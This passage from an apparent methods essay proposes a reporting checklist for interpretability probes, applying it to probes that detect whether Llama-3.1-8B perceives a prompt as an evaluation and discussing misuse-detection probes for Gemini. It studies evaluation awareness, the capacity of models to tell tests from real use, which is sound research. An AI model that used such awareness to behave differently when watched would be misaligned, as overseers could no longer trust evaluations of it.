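The headroom belongs on line 5 if it is small, and a robustness value can go on line 8.

The closest precedent is AGReMA, a guideline for reporting mediation analyses in health research. *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces its 25-item checklist and identifies nine items as a short version for papers where mediation is a secondary topic. The short version includes the effects of interest, the causal assumptions and the estimates with their uncertainty, but leaves out sensitivity analysis. A checklist for probing studies should include sensitivity analysis, because an omitted text feature is often the most likely reason a result is wrong.

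### The form applied to an evaluation-awareness probe

Devbunova studies two probes and makes a different claim about each. These entries use layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Missing" marks information that Devbunova doesn't report.

| Line | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | It mostly detects benchmark format | It learned the concept of evaluation |
| 2. Estimand | Effect of format with context fixed (implied by the design) | Effect of context with format fixed (implied by the design) |
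| 3. Surface features | Format, length and tone | Format; length matched for only part of the data |
| 4. Raw score | Classified 98.8% of benchmark questions and 0% of casual user messages as evaluation; no separate validation data | About 98% accuracy on test data, if the four groups are the same size |
| 5. Floor and gain | Missing, but format alone would score 100% on the original contrast | Missing; format alone would score about 50% |
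| 6. Concept effect | 4.3 points in benchmark format, 0 in casual format; format effect 94.5 to 98.8 points; intervals missing | 91.3 points in benchmark format, 100 in casual format; intervals missing |
| 7. Intervention | Not needed | Not needed |
| 8. Main assumption | Rewriting a message changes only its format; sensitivity result missing | The probe doesn't recognise the source of a prompt; assumption and sensitivity result both missing |
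| 9. Claims not supported | That Llama has no representation of evaluation | That the result holds for other models |

The gaps matter much less for the standard probe. If the group of rewritten messages also contained 1,076 prompts, the 95% interval for the 94.5-point format effect would be only about ±1.4 points. The missing floor doesn't weaken the claim either, because format already had a perfect score and the activations could not have improved on it.

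The claim about the retrained probe is stronger, and the missing information could overturn it. A word-count classifier fitted to the same four groups would have been an easy way to estimate the floor, and a high score would have indicated that the probe might be recognising the source of each prompt.

Neither claim is about what the model uses, so the intervention line can stay blank. An experiment by Heidari and colleagues shows what could go there. They added the direction of a different evaluation probe to the activations of four models while the models generated answers. Another language model then rated how much each answer showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

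A careful entry would say that adding this direction can make a model express more awareness of being tested, but would not claim that the model normally uses the direction for this purpose. Without the edit, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the rating stayed below 0.19 in all six models that Heidari and colleagues probed. These correlations are less negligible than they look, because at most 6.1% of any model's answers were rated above 0, and even a probe that ranked all of those answers first would have reached only about 0.4. But the best random directions had similar correlations, which were higher than the probe's in four of the six models.

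### Choosing words that match the evidence

Researchers disagree about how strong a claim is when it uses a common verb such as "encodes". Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" as a conclusion from probing. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in their coding rules, but as a claim of association in the checklist at the end of the same paper. When seven language models applied the coding rules to the same 186 claims, the share labeled as too strongly worded ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model.

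The simplest remedy is for a paper to define its verb. Where it doesn't, these minimum standards seem reasonable:

| Wording | Least evidence needed | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "X is decodable from the activations" | A score above chance on new examples | A score on the examples used to fit the probe |
| "The activations add information about X" | A gain over the declared surface features, with an interval above zero | A high raw score |
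| "The probe detects X" | A concept effect with the surface fixed | High accuracy only where the surface and the concept agree |
| "The model represents X" | A concept effect that holds for new wordings and sources, and a control for what the probe itself learned | A gain over one list of surface features |
| "The model uses X" | The evidence for "represents", plus an edit that changes the output as predicted and more than random edits do | An effective edit to a direction that may carry only a surface feature |
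| "The model knows X" | The evidence for "uses", on more than one kind of task | An accurate probe and a correct answer |

The standards for "represents" and "knows" are the most debatable. Some neuroscientists take "represents" to imply a role in behaviour, and anyone who uses the word that way needs the same evidence as for "uses". People usually say that someone knows a fact if that person can apply it in different situations, so probing one kind of statement gives only weak evidence of knowledge. A researcher who means something less demanding by "knows" could write "represents" instead.

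### Detectors and engineering

A team that wants a working detector may not need to know what its probe reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect people misusing Google's language model for cyberattacks. The probes were tested on long prompts, conversations with several turns and attackers who adapted to the defences. Existing types of probe performed poorly when inputs became much longer. New architectures solved this problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to be reliable across a broad range of inputs. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

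This is a strong case for judging detectors by their accuracy when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues, who favour causal reporting, cite the Gemini paper as an example of wording that matches its evidence. A detector team can leave the intervention line blank and avoid the word "represents".

But the team still has to decide which changes to test, and varying the concept and the surface separately is a good way to find weaknesses. Anyone using Devbunova's standard probe as a detector would care about its false alarms, whatever they thought about representations.

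In the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argues more broadly for treating the field as engineering. The team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems it wants to solve. This kind of research may not make any causal claims.

Lin and Liu reply that their protocol wouldn't apply to such research, provided it also avoids causal language. Joshi and colleagues object to the approach itself, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

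That demand is fair, but a researcher can often meet it by choosing harder proxy tasks. The two sides would probably agree on many of the experiments. Causal terms are most useful when a result reaches people who didn't run the experiments, such as a regulator who must decide whether a probe is evidence that a model is honest.

### Premature rules and empty rituals

Formal reporting rules could also come too early. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how findings about circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, depend on defensible choices of method. It reports a "flip rate" of 0.73, and standardising the most influential choice, the metric, removed only 0.14 of that. A rule prescribing one metric would therefore leave most of the instability while making the results look more comparable.

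Lin and Liu answer that they don't prescribe a method, but ask authors to state the assumptions their experiments already require. This is a good reply, because readers most need to know about authors' choices when those choices affect the result. For probes, this suggests reporting the range of scores across layers, wordings and random seeds alongside the main score.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes guidelines that researchers would develop through continuous collaborative review. It also describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each guideline. Continuous review suits a field whose methods are still changing. The automated check is easier to game, since authors could learn which sentences satisfy it.

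Some evidence from other fields suggests that a reporting guideline may have little effect on what studies report. *Adherence of SARS‐CoV‐2 Seroepidemiologic Studies to the ROSES‐S Reporting Guideline* measured how fully studies of Covid antibodies followed a guideline written for them. Median adherence was 47.3% before the guideline was published, 50.9% in the first five months afterwards and 46.6% over roughly the next year. There was no lasting improvement, though some of the later studies may have been under way before the guideline was published.

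Researchers can also report a sensitivity analysis as a routine step without considering what it shows. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a review by Blum and colleagues of 87 papers that used the E-value. Only 39% named a specific confounder that the study had not accounted for, and 38% gave an E-value for the main estimate but not for its confidence interval. Among papers in which confounding was judged unlikely to affect the results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the interval. This means the interval already included the value for no effect, so no confounder was needed to explain the result away.

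VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that authors tend to report E-values when they are large and omit them otherwise. They propose that journals require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study meant to provide causal evidence. Blum and colleagues also sampled 69 comparison papers from the same journals, and 52 didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues offer the AGReMA checklist to help researchers think about what to report, and they don't want journals to impose it on every paper.

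A sensible compromise for probes would be to require the floor, the gain and the concept effect, and leave the other lines to the authors' judgement. The floor and the concept effect each take an experiment whose result could count against the author's claim, whereas an author can copy a sentence about unmeasured text features from one paper to the next.
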